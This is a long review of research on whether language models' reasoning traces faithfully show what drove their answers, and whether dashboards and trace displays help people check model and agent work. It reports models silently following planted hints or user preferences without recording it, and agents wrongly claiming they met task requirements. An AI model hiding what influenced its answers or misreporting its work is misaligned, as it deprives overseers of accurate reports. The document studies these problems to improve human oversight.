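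Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and Young scored the traces in two ways. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer. The other accepted any trace with a telltale keyword, such as "professor", and sent the rest to three other LLMs.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three LLMs |
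|---|---|---|
| "You gave this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All of these | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Nearly every trace mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge found the professor's opinion treated as a reason for the answer in little more than half of them. Scores for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and Young found that a model's size was a poor predictor of its score.

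DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judges applied different criteria. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so the difference between 25% in 2025 and about 70% in 2026 does not show that traces became more faithful.

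Young also searched for keywords in the trace and the final answer separately. About 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A reviewer who gets only the answer and its built-in explanation would usually see no sign of the hint. These tests used raw traces, so it is unknown whether a commercial trace summary would still mention the hint.

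### Newer models and less obvious influences

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. They asked the models about matters of opinion, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them clues about the user's views. Some clues stated the preference outright, while others were material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The clues appeared either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. The researchers counted how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the clue.

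All 15 models recorded that decision less often when the clue came through a tool or when they had to infer the preference. When DeepSeek V4 Pro ran at the lower of its two effort settings and got raw material from a tool, about a quarter of its answers matched the preference with no record of the decision. Telling the models to name the source of every influence narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four.

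That quarter is probably too high as an estimate of hidden influence. Each issue had two sides, and across all models between 43% and 58% of answers matched the user's, so some may have matched by chance. A weak clue would leave more of these chance matches, where there is no influence for a trace to record. But the pattern still matters to anyone reviewing a tool like Caddy, which gets its material from searches. The hint tests mostly place the influence openly in the question, where traces seem most likely to mention it.

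Researchers also need special access to run these tests on the raw traces of current Claude or GPT models, which many reviewers use.

If a trace mentions no improper influence, how much that should reassure a reviewer depends on how often traces mention such influences when they occur. Suppose that 10 answers in 100 are improperly influenced and that no trace mentions an influence that didn't occur. If traces mention the real influences 70% of the time, 93 traces will mention none, and 3 of those 93 answers, or about 3%, will still have been influenced. If traces mention them only 25% of the time, the figure is 7.5 out of 97.5, or almost 8%, which is only slightly below the 10% risk before the reviewer reads the trace.

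A model can easily omit a hint from its trace, however, because it can copy an answer without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier research, notes that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform the task. It also cites evidence that models can keep generating reasoning long after settling on an answer. A trace is therefore more credible for a long calculation than for a question the model could have answered immediately.

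### Faithful, valid and right

Three questions about a trace are easy to confuse: whether it shows what determined the answer, whether its steps follow from one another, and whether the answer is right. The deadline problem can produce traces with many combinations of these properties.

| What happened | Faithful? | Steps valid? | Answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model treats 2026 as a leap year, gets 19 March, then wrongly adds a day "because the day of the letter doesn't count" | Yes | No | Yes, 20 March |
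| The adviser suggests 20 March, the model copies it, and the trace shows a correct calculation without mentioning the suggestion | No | Yes | Yes, 20 March |
| The model calculates correctly from an out-of-date page that gives the wrong time limit | Yes | Yes | No |
| The adviser suggests 25 March, the model copies it, and the trace miscounts to fit | No | No | No |

In the first row, the count from 20 February already excluded the day of the letter, so adding a day was a second mistake that cancelled the first. A supervisor who checked only the date would approve the answer. For a letter dated 20 April, where the leap year makes no difference, the same extra day would change the correct deadline of 18 May to 19 May. A flawed step can therefore matter even when the answer is right, particularly if the reviewer is deciding whether to rely on the tool again.

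Models can also reach right answers despite errors in the trace. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments in which the model still gave the right answer after researchers cut a trace short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer may not have depended on the altered steps, but the model may equally have corrected the mistakes silently, which weakens the result as evidence of unfaithfulness.

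A study can test whether people find a bad step in a trace separately from whether the model was right. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, began with 140 problems and kept the 27 that a model answered correctly in all six formats they were comparing. They then inserted a single known error into some of the traces.

### Whether an unfaithful trace is still useful

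A reviewer can check the steps in a trace even if the model reached its answer another way, just as readers usually check a proof without a record of how it was found. If the steps in a trace are that eight days remained in February and that twenty more lead to 20 March, the supervisor can confirm both, even though the model really copied the date from the adviser. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes a related point about automated monitoring, that a trace may contain useful evidence even if it does not faithfully explain the answer.

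This is a good argument, but it doesn't give the trace any special authority. A post-hoc explanation of the deadline can be checked in the same way and is easier to read. The raw trace adds the doubt about the day of the letter, the sort of detail a summary may drop.

The argument also works only where the visible steps are enough to judge the conclusion. In the earlier example of the late challenge, both stated reasons were true, but the draft was wrong because it left out an exception. Some reviewers instead need to know what determined the output. If a model ranks job applicants, someone checking for discrimination needs a faithful trace, because a list of sound reasons is no help if the applicant's name was decisive.

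In practice, a trace can add surprisingly little. Gema and colleagues asked an LLM, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect which answers had followed the user's preference. Giving it the trace as well as the answer raised its AUC by 0.003 to 0.019, and the gains for clues that came through tools were too small to distinguish from zero. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained 0.020 to 0.027.

Checking an argument also takes a competent checker. Li and colleagues had models analyse computer code for security flaws and gave the analyses to a jury of three LLMs, together with the code and the reference answer. The jury labelled as incorrect only 4 of 34 analyses that people had judged incorrect. It unanimously accepted one in which a model claimed that hidden null characters would make a program underestimate the space it needed. The claim is wrong because every function involved stops reading at the same null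 character. Two human reviewers rejected it. Experiments on readers have to test how well people without such expertise do.

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University disputes that a trace shows a model thinking. Palod and colleagues say this treats the trace as a "provenance explanation", an account of where the answer came from. Besides evidence of unfaithfulness, they cite experiments in which traces helped produce right answers but had no meaning a reader could use. If such traces can help, a better answer doesn't prove that the model followed the argument its trace seems to make.

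The objection is a persuasive reason not to treat a trace as a transcript, but those experiments show what can happen and don't establish that ordinary traces are uninformative. In Young's test, many traces did report the hint that had changed the answer. Li and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside a model that was associated with identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, but suppressing random patterns changed it in 5 to 11, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

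*Legibility is Not Interpretability* mentions an intermediate view, on which a trace is a computational state that the model happens to store as text. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme, and it explains why the text can matter to the answer without being a reliable report. A supervisor who reads "I considered late challenges and ruled them out" in a trace cannot confirm that this happened, but can open the linked page and check whether it allows late challenges.

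## Dashboards that break a trace into steps that can be checked

A reviewer can check the steps of a reasoning trace without knowing whether the trace is faithful, but there may be a great many steps. The 13 traces used in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) averaged 156 sentences. Dashboard designers try to reduce the reading by showing which steps depend on which and, in some designs, marking steps that look wrong.

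### From a trace to a dashboard

Chen and colleagues' dashboard, ReasonDiag, processes a trace in five stages:

1. The software splits the trace into steps, one per sentence.
2. An LLM tags each step by its function, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating, expressing doubt or checking earlier work. It also separates steps that make a checkable claim from remarks such as "Let us consider this approach".
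3. An LLM links each checkable step to its premises, which are the earlier steps it relies on. The original question counts as a possible premise.
4. Two automatic checks flag suspect steps. A fact-checking program searches the web for evidence for and against each claim. To check the logic, an LLM translates the step and its premises into formulas, and a program called Z3 tests whether the formulas can all be true together.
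5. The dashboard draws the steps as circles, joins them to their premises with lines, and colours the flagged ones red. Clicking on a red circle opens the evidence behind the flag, and the original text stays available alongside.

Suppose an adviser asks how long a client will need to clear her rent arrears. She owed £960, has paid £40 a month for six months, and can now pay £60 a month. She still owes £720, so the right answer is 12 months. The trace below contains a planted subtraction error.

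| Step | Tags | Premises | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She has paid 40 × 6 = £240. | Calculation; paid = 240 | The question | Follows |
| 2. She still owes 960 − 240 = £780. | Calculation; owed = 780 | The question, step 1 | Flagged, because the difference is 720 |
| 3. At £60 a month, that takes 780 ÷ 60 = 13 months. | Calculation; answer = 13 | The question, step 2 | Follows, but from a wrong figure |

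Step 3 correctly divides a wrong number. ReasonDiag would fill the step's circle green and outline it in red to show that the step is sound but depends on a faulty one. A supervisor who started from the answer could follow the red line back to step 2 and check a single subtraction.

The links also help reveal mistakes when all the arithmetic is correct. If the model had misread £40 as £30, it would have calculated 30 × 6 = 180, then 960 − 180 = 780, and again arrived at 13 months. A reviewer would find the mistake only by comparing the £30 with the question.

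A missing step is harder to flag. Suppose the landlord had added a £60 court fee, and the trace got the subtraction right but left out the fee. Every step would pass, but the answer would be 12 months when it should be 13. If the fee was in the adviser's question, a dashboard could list it as a fact that no step used. If it was only in a document the model never opened, the trace would contain no sign of it.

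### The same solution in four displays

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the display makes a difference when the reasoning stays the same. They used grade-school word problems with solutions of four to seven steps. An LLM tagged the facts, formulas, calculations, variables and final answer in each solution. Another LLM then combined the tagged text with a template to produce a web page in one of four styles. Applied to the rent problem, they would look like this:

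- Plain text presents the solution as ordinary paragraphs.
- Interactive text reveals one step at a time, with forward and back buttons. A side panel summarises the problem, and each figure keeps the same colour wherever it appears.
- Pseudo-code has lines such as "owed = 960 − 240", with a panel that tracks the current values.
- The graph has boxes for 960 and 240, with arrows leading to a box for 780.

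None of the displays flagged the error. Readers had to decide whether the solution was right and, if not, name the faulty step. Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates, excluded four whose answering times were extremely short or long, and randomly assigned each person to one display.

| Display | Correct judgements | Faulty step identified | Average time per item | Possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
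| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds | 71–82% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds | 78–90% |
| Pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds | 81–92% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds | 84–95% |

The pool held 450 faulty solutions and 50 correct ones. Each person received nine faulty solutions, one for each of nine types of error, and one correct solution. Someone who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any display. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio because a balanced set covering every type of error would have needed 18 problems, and they thought people would lose focus.

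The ranges in the last column follow from the nine-to-one ratio, which makes accuracy equal to 0.9 times the catch rate plus 0.1 times the share of correct solutions that readers accepted. Each range runs from the catch rate if readers accepted every correct solution to the catch rate if they accepted none. The range for the graph lies entirely above the range for plain text, so readers with the graph caught more errors however many correct solutions each group accepted.

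They may also have rejected more good work. Each person judged only one correct solution, which leaves about 31 judgements per display for estimating false alarms (correct work that a reader marks as wrong). Zhou and colleagues chart accuracy on the correct solutions in an appendix but do not analyse it. This gap is serious for a supervisor whose drafts are mostly right, because even a small rise in false alarms would affect many drafts.

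The figures for identifying the faulty step are more persuasive. Readers who had only become more suspicious would improve little on this measure, because a guess among four to seven steps is usually wrong. Accuracy was 19 percentage points higher with the graph than with plain text, which suggests that the graph helped people see where the solution failed.

It is less clear which feature helped. All three interactive displays had the side panel, the summary and the colours, which the plain text lacked. The differences among the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that a graph is better than well-organised text. Zhou and colleagues also found no significant differences in time when they compared the displays in pairs. The paper prints identical test results for accuracy, identifying the faulty step and time, which is almost certainly a reporting error,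 but the separate pairwise results do support the gains in accuracy and in finding the step.

### Highlights that made readers more lenient

Zhou and colleagues based their colour coding on *HoT* (2025), whose experiment on readers had a less encouraging result. In that method, the model repeats the question with the key facts highlighted, then highlights where its answer uses them. The researchers collected 60 correct answers to arithmetic and reading questions and 60 containing errors the models had made themselves. Each of 63 students judged ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had at most two minutes for each.

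| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers rejected (catch rate) | 72% | 55% |

Highlights cut review time by a quarter, but the share of wrong answers caught fell by 17 points. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers also narrowed from 51 points to 39, so by this measure reviewers got worse at telling them apart. *HoT* argues that highlights would still raise accuracy in practice because models are usually right. On these figures, accuracy would rise if more than about three in four answers were right, but reviewers would still accept more wrong answers than they would without highlights.

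The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results were opposite. Colour may make a planted error easier to see, because the changed number no longer matches the same quantity elsewhere. When a model makes its own mistake, it may highlight the facts it used but not the one it overlooked, and the colours could then make the wrong answer look well supported.

### Six ways of writing the reasoning

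Lim and colleagues changed the reasoning text itself by prompting GPT-5 in six ways, each of which produced a different format. For the error-finding task, they took nine of their 27 problems, which covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions, and prepared 42 traces with one planted error each. Each of the 50 participants saw one problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without.

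| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Noticed a problem in faulty traces | Named the right step | False alarms on correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Sub-questions solved in order | 22% | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
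| Several traces with a majority vote | 0% | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |
| A direct answer | 6% | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer plans and decompositions, while plain text better supports finding errors. Their counts support the claim about plain text only for locating an error, not for noticing one. People noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of faulty traces in every format, and the rate was slightly lower for plain text than for the others. Of the people who named a step, 95% chose the right one with plain text, compared with 90% for sub-questions and 57% for a plan and its execution.

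The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The rate was 8% for plain text and 19% to 21% for the two most popular structured formats, but plain text produced only two false alarms and the structured formats five each. Chance could easily produce that difference. The preference for plans was also slight, with 13 people choosing them and 11 choosing plain text.

The answers about sub-questions give a better reason not to rely on what users say they like. Sixteen of the 50 people, more than chose any other format, said sub-questions best helped them evaluate a solution critically instead of accepting it. Yet this format had the highest rate of false alarms and no advantage in catching errors.

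Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning and changed its layout, whereas Lim and colleagues compared different texts, so their findings on whether structure helps do not necessarily conflict. A plan followed by its execution is longer to read and partly repeats itself. If the plan says to subtract the payments and a later step subtracts them wrongly, a reader may sense a conflict and blame the wrong part. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that length, wording and detail varied along with the format.

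Their "plain" text was also a list of separate steps, so it resembled Zhou and colleagues' interactive text more than the paragraphs that did worst in that experiment. Both results are compatible with a design rule of separating the steps of the original reasoning and showing how they connect, without asking the model to add a layer of planning. Neither experiment tested that rule directly.

The mix of problems also differed between formats, so the rows of the table do not compare quite the same task. Lim and colleagues could plant errors in the factual questions for only two formats, sub-questions and templates. The faulty traces in the other four therefore all came from arithmetic and logic problems.

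Both experiments used planted errors in short solutions. A planted error has a definite location, and a reader can check all of a four-step solution in a minute. A real trace may have dozens of steps, some of which the model later corrects, and its worst fault may be an omission. High catch rates on short solutions do not show that a graph helps readers check a trace of 150 sentences, where a dashboard would save the most work.

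### When a flag is wrong or missing

Automatic flags are meant to show reviewers where to look in a long trace. Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag's flags on their 13 long traces, after annotators had labelled the 1,171 sentences that made checkable claims. They measured precision, the share of flagged steps that were wrong, and recall, the share of wrong steps that the software flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
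|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 31% | 80% |
| GPT-5, asked whether each sentence is wrong | 43% | 66% |

These are averages over the 13 traces. At ReasonDiag's rates, a trace with 100 checkable steps, ten of them wrong, would have about 26 flags. Eight would mark real errors, 18 would mark sound steps, and two errors would go unflagged.

Chen and colleagues accepted many false flags to miss fewer errors. ReasonDiag flags a factual claim if it finds conflicting sources or no sources, and it flags a deduction that contains even a small leap. They argue that a false flag takes only a quick check to dismiss, while a missed error can force the user to search the whole trace. But users will do that only if they suspect that an error was missed. A reviewer who has checked all 26 flags has no sign that two errors remain and may think the review is complete.

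False flags also spread through the links between steps. In one trace, the model made a correct statement about sums of consecutive integers. The fact-checker found a related but different claim online and marked the statement as refuted. Later steps depended on it, so ReasonDiag flagged 18 steps in a row. Errors that spread this way accounted for 44% of all false flags. A user can follow the same links back to the original statement and dismiss the whole run with one check, but only if they can judge that statement.

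Sixteen people with varied academic backgrounds tried ReasonDiag on two traces and rated it highly, with an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. A mathematics student with little knowledge of AI worked back from the answer of a 97-step trace and found that the model had not reduced a digit after borrowing from it in a subtraction. Another participant noticed that a model had qualified a recalled baseball statistic with "but I'm not sure" and later used it as fact. Several complained of visual clutter, and one said it was impossible to tell which circles the lines connected when many of them crossed.

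Chen and colleagues' interviews show that people can use the ReasonDiag dashboard and like it, but in Lim and colleagues' experiment, liking a format was a poor guide to how well people did with it. The interviews can't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that ReasonDiag helps people find errors compared with reading plain text, because no group read plain text and the study didn't measure how often participants were right.

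Flags could also change how people read unflagged text. One participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies in online writing, worried that people may assume text without highlights is fine. The researchers suggest using fewer highlights and delaying them. The concern was one person's comment, not a measured effect, but the risk seems greater for a dashboard that colours unflagged steps green. *HoT* also cites earlier research in which poor highlights made people less accurate at classifying text.

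None of these experiments measured how often reviewers caught errors when some flags were wrong or missing. Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues showed no automatic flags. A proper test would leave some real errors unflagged, flag some sound steps, and compare the results with those of reviewers who saw the same traces without flags. Until then, a dashboard should at least distinguish steps that passed a check from steps that no program checked.

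### Dashboards for agent runs

An agent's trace includes actions as well as reasoning. It may contain tool calls (requests to other software, such as a search engine), the results of those calls, changes to files, and error messages. A reviewer has to judge both the final output and whether the agent did what it reported.

hamel.dev's *What makes a good custom interface for reviewing LLM outputs?* (2025), part of Hamel Husain's guide to evaluating LLM software, recommends building a viewer for the particular job. A drafted email should look like an email, and code should have the usual colouring. The reviewer should be able to open the full trace, including the user's input, tool calls and reasoning, but less important details should start in collapsed sections. Keyboard shortcuts and a progress count speed up the work. Traces that automatic tests have flagged should come first. The guide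 also advises keeping the interface minimal, and it admits that few projects need all these features. These recommendations come from practice, and the guide offers no measurements of accuracy.

The case for collapsing detail is strong. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. The runs averaged 12 steps, but only a quarter of the steps contained anything a person would need to check the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Their viewer, also called HANSEL, picks out the web pages that contain the evidence and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same search terms and filters. If the agent looked for flats in the wrong city, the reviewer can see the mistake and correct the search on the reopened page.

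HANSEL found 86% of the evidence pages, and 80% of the pages it selected were relevant. In a test with 14 people, it reduced their effort and the time they took on tasks they completed correctly. The time saved is useful, but it does not show whether people caught more of the agents' mistakes.

Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) describe a viewer for long agent runs in *AgentGUI*. It has a feed that separates reasoning from tool calls, a timeline, a detailed log, a view of the commands the agent ran and a preview of its files. Eight people used it and an existing viewer to answer questions about two runs. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, though one very low score with the existing viewer contributed to the accuracy gap. The questions tested whether people could find information about a run, such as how the agent had spent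 its time and which files it had produced, but not whether they could tell that its result was wrong.

Some viewers also let people act on what they find. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, which marks errors in a coding agent's run in red and lets the user start a new branch from an earlier point. In one example, a user learned from the red marks that the agent had finished its research but failed to put the results into a web page, and worked out that giving it permission to write files would fix the problem. Such errors are easy to flag because the software reports them, whereas a misread price produces no error message.

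In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) measured whether reviewers could tell right outputs from wrong ones. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records its actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated one. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

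The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished runs. Participants correctly rejected or questioned 39% of wrong outputs with a flowchart of the agent's actions, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong outputs often said that the process looked reasonable. The checklist drew attention to whether the result met the request, but it took the longest. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, only two of which had wrong outputs, so the ranking is tentative.

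This result suggests that the success of the graph in Zhou and colleagues' experiment may not extend to every diagram of a trace. A reader can redo each calculation in a graph of an arithmetic solution because the graph contains the actual numbers. A flowchart showing that the agent searched for prices and compared them only outlines the method, which may be sensible even if the agent copied the wrong price.

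For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot, and a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met it. Half the outputs were wrong, and each participant judged four outputs with this display and four with the basic trace.

| | Basic trace | Checklist linked to the trace |
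|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the accuracy, times and confidence ratings, and the counts are calculated from their published averages. The small rise in accuracy came entirely from people accepting two more correct outputs. People caught 54% of the errors with either display. With the checklist, they caught errors faster but were more confident about the ones they missed.

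The ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand to match the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent wrongly reported meeting it. A real system that generated its checklist from the trace could repeat mistakes in the same way. A tick would be better evidence if it came from a separate check of the source, and a different symbol could mark requirements supported only by the agent's account.

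These participants also had about five minutes per output and free use of a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. Everyday reviewers may check less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who said they oversaw agents through spot-checking and rules of thumb rather than full review. Even the participants who checked carefully were limited by what the agent had looked at. One said they could verify particular facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

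## Experiments on whether seeing the trace improves people's judgement

Most of the dashboard experiments compared different ways of laying out reasoning. Testing whether reasoning helps at all also requires a group of people who see only the answer, and three experiments from 2025 and 2026 included one. In all three, people who saw reasoning tended to trust the model more or agree with it more often, but the effect on their judgement ranged from harmful to possibly helpful.

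### Logic problems with a full trace, a summary or neither

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people in the United States ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. One example problem was to pick which of five statements most nearly parallels Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common. For every problem, participants had to consult a model at least once in a chat window before choosing an answer and rating their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

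One group of 187 people saw only the model's answer. A second group of 183 saw the full reasoning trace, followed by a button that revealed the answer. The remaining 189 saw a summary of the trace and the answer together. The researchers chose the ten problems so that the model got five right, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 5.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Trace summary |
|---|---|---|---|
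| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| People's estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Average confidence in an answer | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| AUC of confidence ratings | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.342 | 0.296 |

In a plan registered before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that both kinds of trace would raise scores. Neither did.

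The cleaner comparison is between the summary and the answer alone, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary made almost no difference to scores, but trust rose by about a fifth of a point. Judging from the published averages and the variation between people, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 problems to a gain of about 0.2, so a large benefit on this task is unlikely.

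People who saw the full trace solved 0.72 fewer problems on average than those who saw only the answer, a difference too large to put down to chance. But the trace may not be the only cause, because the full-trace group also used a different model. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's raw traces, so this group saw output from gpt-oss-20b instead. The two models got the same number of problems right, but one model's output may be more confusing or its mistakes more plausible.

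The button is another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people a chance to think before they saw the answer. But it also let people move on without seeing the answer, so someone who misread a long trace and skipped the button would have lost the benefit of a correct answer. A better test would show one group a model's trace and another group a summary of the same trace, and reveal the answer to both in the same way.

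### What the Brier score adds

The Brier score measures how good people's confidence ratings are as forecasts of whether they are right. If *c* is the confidence in an answer, written as a fraction, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over *n* answers

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*c* − *y*)²

Someone who is 80% confident adds 0.04 to the sum if right and 0.64 if wrong. Both calibration and discrimination affect the result. A person who rated every answer at 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the average in any of the three groups.

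The full-trace group had the worst Brier score, mostly because its test score was lower. Average confidence was about 81% with or without the trace. At that confidence, solving 0.72 fewer problems out of ten raises the Brier score by about 0.045, and the actual difference was 0.053.

The overestimates have the same explanation. People who saw the full trace had done worse than the others but estimated their performance no lower, even though the researchers had promised a 40 pence bonus for an accurate estimate. In every group, confidence ratings were only slightly higher on right answers than on wrong ones, and the AUC, which measures how well confidence separates the two, did not differ significantly between groups.

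Asking reviewers how carefully they work may not identify the good ones. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their thinking when using AI tended to overestimate their scores slightly more than others did (correlation 0.18).

Participants also described how they had used the chatbot. In the full-trace group, 35% relied mainly on the model for answers, 31% used the trace as a guide through the problem, and 21% worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's reasoning. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and some asked the model to shorten it. In the summary group, 27.5% relied mainly on the model and 29% compared its reasoning with their own.

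Fernandes and colleagues report one score for all ten problems, so their results give only a minimum for the share of the model's errors that people corrected. The model was right on five problems, so any points above 5 must come from problems it got wrong. If the models answered as they had when the researchers chose the problems, people corrected at least 24% of the model's errors with the answer alone, 22% with the summary and 9% with the full trace. The true figures could be much higher, because some people probably rejected right answers too. A lower score might mean more accepted errors, more rejected right answers, or both.

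### Science problems that most people could not solve

Palod and colleagues gave people a task closer to a reviewer's, which was to judge whether an answer was right. They recruited high school graduates and showed them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to read an explanation but seldom enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

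DeepSeek R1 produced the answers and the raw traces. About 25 people saw each of five displays:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with R1's full trace.
- The answer with a summary of that trace, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- The answer with a post-hoc explanation arguing that it was right, written by another model, DeepSeek V3.
- The answer with two arguments by DeepSeek V3, one for the answer and one against it.

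| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.3 points | 47.3% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude in their abstract that traces and post-hoc explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They also conclude that only the display of arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

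Their figures contradict the first conclusion for the trace. People who saw the trace accepted 54.0% of wrong answers, almost the same as the 54.2% accepted by people who saw no explanation, while acceptance of right answers rose from 60.4% to 75.0%. If the trace had merely been persuasive, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen too.

The results don't support the second conclusion either. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as wide with the trace as with the arguments for and against. With the summary, people also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. False trust was lower with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone, although the paper's introduction describes a significant increase.

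The abstract's description best fits the one-sided argument. Acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for right ones.

### Which differences survive the sampling error

Each percentage in the first two columns comes from only 96 or 100 judgements. A rate near 50% therefore has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and the difference between two groups has a margin of about 14 points.

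None of the displays changed how often people accepted wrong answers by more than the margin of error, about 14 points, compared with showing the answer alone. The largest change was a drop from 54.2% to 46.9% when people saw arguments for and against the answer, which is about half that margin. People accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate with and without the trace, but the data are compatible with the trace raising or lowering that rate by 14 points, so they don't show that it is harmless.

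For right answers, the increases with the trace (14.6 points) and the one-sided argument (13.6 points) just exceed a margin of about 13 points. Both would look weaker after adjusting for each person making several judgements and for the many comparisons in the experiment.

The gap between the acceptance rates has an even larger margin of error, because it combines the errors in both. The trace widened the gap by about 15 points compared with the answer alone, but the margin of error on that difference is 19 points. The difference for the arguments for and against is also smaller than its margin of error. People who saw either display did better than guessing, and people who saw only the answer did not clearly do so, but the experiment is too small to show that either display improved judgement.

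Palod and colleagues report two significant results from a regression that allows for differences between people and problems. Judgements were more accurate when people saw the arguments for and against than when they saw the answer alone (*p* = 0.032), and people accepted more errors with the one-sided argument than with both arguments (*p* = 0.017). These results are less solid than they look. Their intervals are narrower than they would be if every judgement were treated as independent, although accounting for repeated judgements by the same people normally makes intervals wider. In the paper's simpler comparisons of the same groups, both intervals include zero.

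### What the arguments for and against contained

DeepSeek V3 wrote an argument against every answer, including the correct ones. In the published example, R1 solved an integral correctly. V3's argument lists possible mistakes, such as mishandling a substitution or getting a sign wrong, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them. Text like this could make a reader more cautious without pointing to an error.

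The acceptance rates fit that interpretation. Compared with the trace, showing the arguments for and against lowered acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 7 points, so the gap between the two rates did not change. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are right and that these rates hold exactly. A reviewer with the trace would accept 5.4 wrong answers and reject 22.5 right ones. With the arguments for and against, the reviewer would accept 4.7 wrong answers and reject 29.1 right ones, so about nine more right answers would be rejected for each additional wrong answer caught.

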